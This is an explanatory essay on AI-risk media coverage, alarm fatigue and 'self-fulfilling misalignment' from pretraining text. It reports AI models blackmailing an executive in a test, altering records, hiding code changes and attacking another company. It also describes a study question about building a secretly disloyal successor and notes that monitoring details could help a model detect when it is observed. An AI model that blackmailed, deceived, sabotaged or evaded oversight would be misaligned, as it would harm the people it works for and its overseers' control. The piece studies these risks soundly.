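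People can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but institutions have to choose how to use their time. A committee that spends its morning on rogue AI can't also spend it on biased credit scores. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but says the effect on funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts remains open.

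*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considered policy and public debate, and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. As discussion of existential risk grew, attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some areas it had risen. This counts against the idea that existential risk replaced immediate harms as a subject, though attention to immediate harms might have risen faster without the competition. Existential risk was also among the least common types of harm in press coverage of AI in the years just before the blackmail story, according to Allaham and colleagues' study of 27 countries.

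One legislator, Raja Krishnamoorthi, used both kinds of story at the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP. According to the committee's transcript, he used part of his opening statement to describe a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and he praised Illinois legislators for passing a ban on such chatbots. Later he asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about the most extreme scenario in the June study, in which an AI could let an executive called Kyle die. Clark replied that the researchers used extreme, unusual scenarios, and confirmed the result when Krishnamoorthi pressed him. One hearing can't show how Congress divides its time, but researchers could count hearings, grants and reporters' hours before and after a story like the blackmail test.

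### Do repeated alarms make people stop listening?

People might grow tired of AI warnings and ignore them, or pay attention but no longer believe them. Mark Beall's remark at the same hearing about growing "a little numb" to headlines about the race with China is weak evidence of either. He immediately added that he was grateful for the headlines, because they meant the country had at least partly woken up to the challenge.

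The dismissals of AI risk in September 2026 are better evidence of disbelief. On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). A week later, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he wrote that the people now predicting death by AI had earlier said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. He was treating earlier false alarms as a reason to ignore the present one.

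The comparison also shows that an exaggeration can help the other side. The twelve-year figure probably comes from coverage of a 2018 United Nations report, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030. The report did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. Trump's post attacked the exaggerated version, then wrongly claimed that the planet had been cooling.

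Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some other Republicans on Capitol Hill dismissed the warnings as a money grab by the AI companies, which they distrusted more than the technology. Their objection, much like the charge that developers use fear as marketing, is to the companies' motives. It would apply no matter how many warnings had come before, and more accurate headlines would do little to answer it.

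Many politicians were still listening to warnings about AI. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Townhall, which regards the warnings as fearmongering, reports that a POLITICO poll that month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

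Two senators showed a different kind of fatigue. In AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, Republican senator Rick Scott answered a question about AI rules by asking whether Congress had secured elections or balanced a budget. He doubted that Congress could act, which is different from doubting that the danger is real. Democratic senator Mark Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

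Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 drew a much stronger response than the warnings before it. If people had simply grown numb, the response should have been weaker. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, so real events may have restored some of the credibility lost through earlier exaggerations. Numbness and restored credibility could exist together, which would make either one hard to detect.

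### What would a test of lost trust look like?

There is some evidence from outside AI that false alarms do harm. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Residents there had probably learned to take warnings less seriously.

Nobody can yet check a prediction about AI at the end of the decade, whereas residents know within an hour or so whether a tornado they were warned about has come. The blackmail test was not a prediction, but Entrepreneur's headline that a new model "will likely blackmail you" turned it into one. Most readers who used the model would have found that it did not blackmail them.

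Some of the latest warnings could publicly turn out to be wrong. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he worried a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, critics will probably call the warning a false alarm. Amodei wrote about what such a swarm might be able to do, not what it would do, but that distinction is easily left out of a headline.

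Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and Hou and colleagues' study of catastrophic-risk articles can't show whether exaggerated warnings about AI lower trust in later ones, because neither measured how people respond to a new warning after learning that an earlier one was exaggerated. An experiment could show one group an exaggerated report of a test and another group an accurate report, then tell both groups how the researchers had set up the test. A few weeks later, it could measure how far each group believed a new, well-supported warning. If the first group believed it less, exaggeration would be the likely cause.

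Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing fatigue. They write that messages about extinction have "not produced sustained mobilization", and suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They report that people are more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. A message can fail for any of those three reasons the first time someone hears it, so the lack of mobilization is not evidence that repetition wears people out. The paper also appeared ten months before Coxon's posts.

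### The cost of playing a danger down

Reporters who fear crying wolf could respond by understating every danger, but that has costs too. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In a simple version, suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p. The precaution is worth its cost when

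pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

A testing programme that costs $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion accident is worthwhile if the accident has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. Calling the accident "very unlikely" therefore doesn't show that the programme is a waste. For the same reason, reporters are justified in investigating and reporting an unlikely danger, but they should say how unlikely it is and not present a 0.1% chance as a probable event.

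Newspapers can take a warning too lightly, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An editor who had dismissed the blackmail test as a publicity stunt would have kept readers from learning that a commercial model could write a usable threat without anyone telling it to.

### How could a story change a model?

One alleged harm is that writing about dangerous AI helps to create it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, including film plot summaries, novels, forum posts, research papers and news reports in which an AI resists its makers. The model learns how such texts usually continue. For example, if a 
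text begins with a computer discovering that the crew plans to switch it off, the computer is more likely to resist than to accept the shutdown.

Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. If this training does not cover a type of situation, the model may act like the AI characters in the text it learned from.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviours that a model, before later training, draws on when it has to act as a particular character. If stories about bad AI make the model worse, they call the result "self-fulfilling misalignment".

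### Anthropic's account of the blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the blackmail. It concluded that gaps in its safety training, which let the model fall back on its pretraining, were largely responsible. It had also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour and whether other parts of the training had an unintended effect.

Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, and it did not include tasks in which the model uses tools, such as reading and sending a company's emails. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour declined only slightly and soon levelled off. This fits the idea that the training failed to correct a tendency the model already had.

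The company thought the model had most likely learned this tendency from science fiction. It tried several kinds of extra training, with these results:

| Extra training material | What the test measured | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | Average of three tests, including blackmail | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with the model reasoning about its values | Average of three tests | 22% | 3% |
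| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories of well-behaved AI | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The third row shows the most striking result. In those conversations the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the material was quite different from the test. Yet it achieved a similar result to the largest set of test-like scenarios, which was about 28 times its size. The stories in the fourth row were not about blackmail either. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained the AI character's choices.

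Low blackmail scores are limited evidence of good behaviour, because correcting one famous behaviour does not remove the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In a further study on Anthropic's research blog, frontier models in other simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them.

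The results are also stronger evidence about the remedy than about the cause. Good stories may improve a model whether or not bad stories harmed it, just as extra lessons can improve a pupil's spelling whatever caused the mistakes. Anthropic did not test the cause directly, which would have meant retraining Claude from the beginning without science fiction.

Press reports of Anthropic's explanation for Claude's blackmail threats tended to repeat the part about fictional stories and leave out the gap in the company's training. Ars Technica's headline, for example, was *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed "internet text" but also admitted that its own later training "wasn't making it better". Both parts matter for accountability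 because Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's training.

### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues carried out a more direct test on small models. They trained four versions, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- **Unfiltered.** This version read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
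- **Filtered.** The researchers removed documents that mentioned AI, or intelligent machines and other non-human characters in a bad light, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This affected about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- **Extra bad examples.** This version read the ordinary text plus AI-written documents in which AI systems chose harmful actions. The additions made up about 1% of the total.
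- **Extra good examples.** This version read the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behaved well when the stakes were high.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. One question asked the model to design its own successor, which it could make loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own goals. The researchers had written extra documents about situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second, to see whether the lessons carried over. The table shows how often each version chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

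| Version | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good examples changed the answers to unfamiliar questions. The version with extra bad examples lost the unfiltered version's slight preference for good behaviour, but it did not clearly prefer bad behaviour. It chose the bad option about half the time, as a model picking at random would.

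All four models then went through the same training as assistants. Surprisingly, the version that had read extra bad examples then chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered version. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model has read many examples of it. However, when they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of good examples lasted too. When all the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered one.

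These models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. They could not have done a task like the blackmail test, which requires reading emails and composing a message. The team also had the resources to train each version only once. It is unknown whether the effects are as large in commercial models, which go through much more training afterwards.

### Has anyone shown that news is to blame?

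Neither Anthropic nor Tice and colleagues isolated news coverage as a cause. Four kinds of writing come up in this debate, and the evidence about each is different:

| Kind of writing | Its place in the evidence | Separate test as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Anthropic's most likely source; positive stories reduced blackmail | No, only as a remedy |
| Forum posts | The Next Web mentions Reddit threads; Anthropic refers more generally to internet text | No |
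| Research papers | Tice and colleagues count AI safety papers as part of the problem text and included imitations among their added documents | No |
| News reports | Tice and colleagues included imitations among their added documents | No |

The filtered version can't settle the question either, because the filter removed all four kinds together, along with neutral writing about AI. A model trained on almost no text about AI may also answer differently because it has learned little about how an AI is supposed to act.

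Coverage of the blackmail test can't have caused the original blackmail, because Claude wrote its threats before anyone had reported them. Older news about AI could have contributed, and later models' training data may include accounts of the test.

The amount of text also matters. If newspapers published 1,000 articles about the blackmail test, each 1,000 tokens long, they would total one million tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, 5,500 times as many, and got a rise of six percentage points. Real coverage of one story is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect by itself. But the effect may not shrink in proportion, because a model may learn from a fairly small number of documents even when the rest of the collection is huge. Tice and colleagues list this among the questions for future work.

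Researchers could isolate the effect of the news by training two models on the same text, but replacing the reports of AI misbehaviour with reports on other subjects for one of them. They could train a third model on the same text with accurate reports in place of sensational ones. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible. The third model would be especially useful because even an accurate article about the blackmail test describes an AI that blackmails someone.

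### Better training data or fewer stories?

Filtering helped in the experiment, but much less than adding good examples, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so it seems better to train a model on examples of temptation and restraint than to leave both out. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worth using for certain texts, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

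Adding data is also practical, because a company could use it to improve a model it has nearly finished. When the researchers added good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished assistant chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. However, adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

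Asking journalists to write less about AI misbehaviour would be a poor substitute for action by developers. Training data would still include novels, films, research papers and decades of old news on the subject. Developers choose that data and can test its effects on their models, while a reporter who drops a story cannot know whether doing so made any model safer. Dropping the story would also deprive readers of information.

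Many people now ask chatbots about current events. If a developer filtered all reports of AI misbehaviour out of its training data, its chatbot could tell them little about the developer's own failures. Adding examples of good AI behaviour instead avoids this, because the reports stay in the data.
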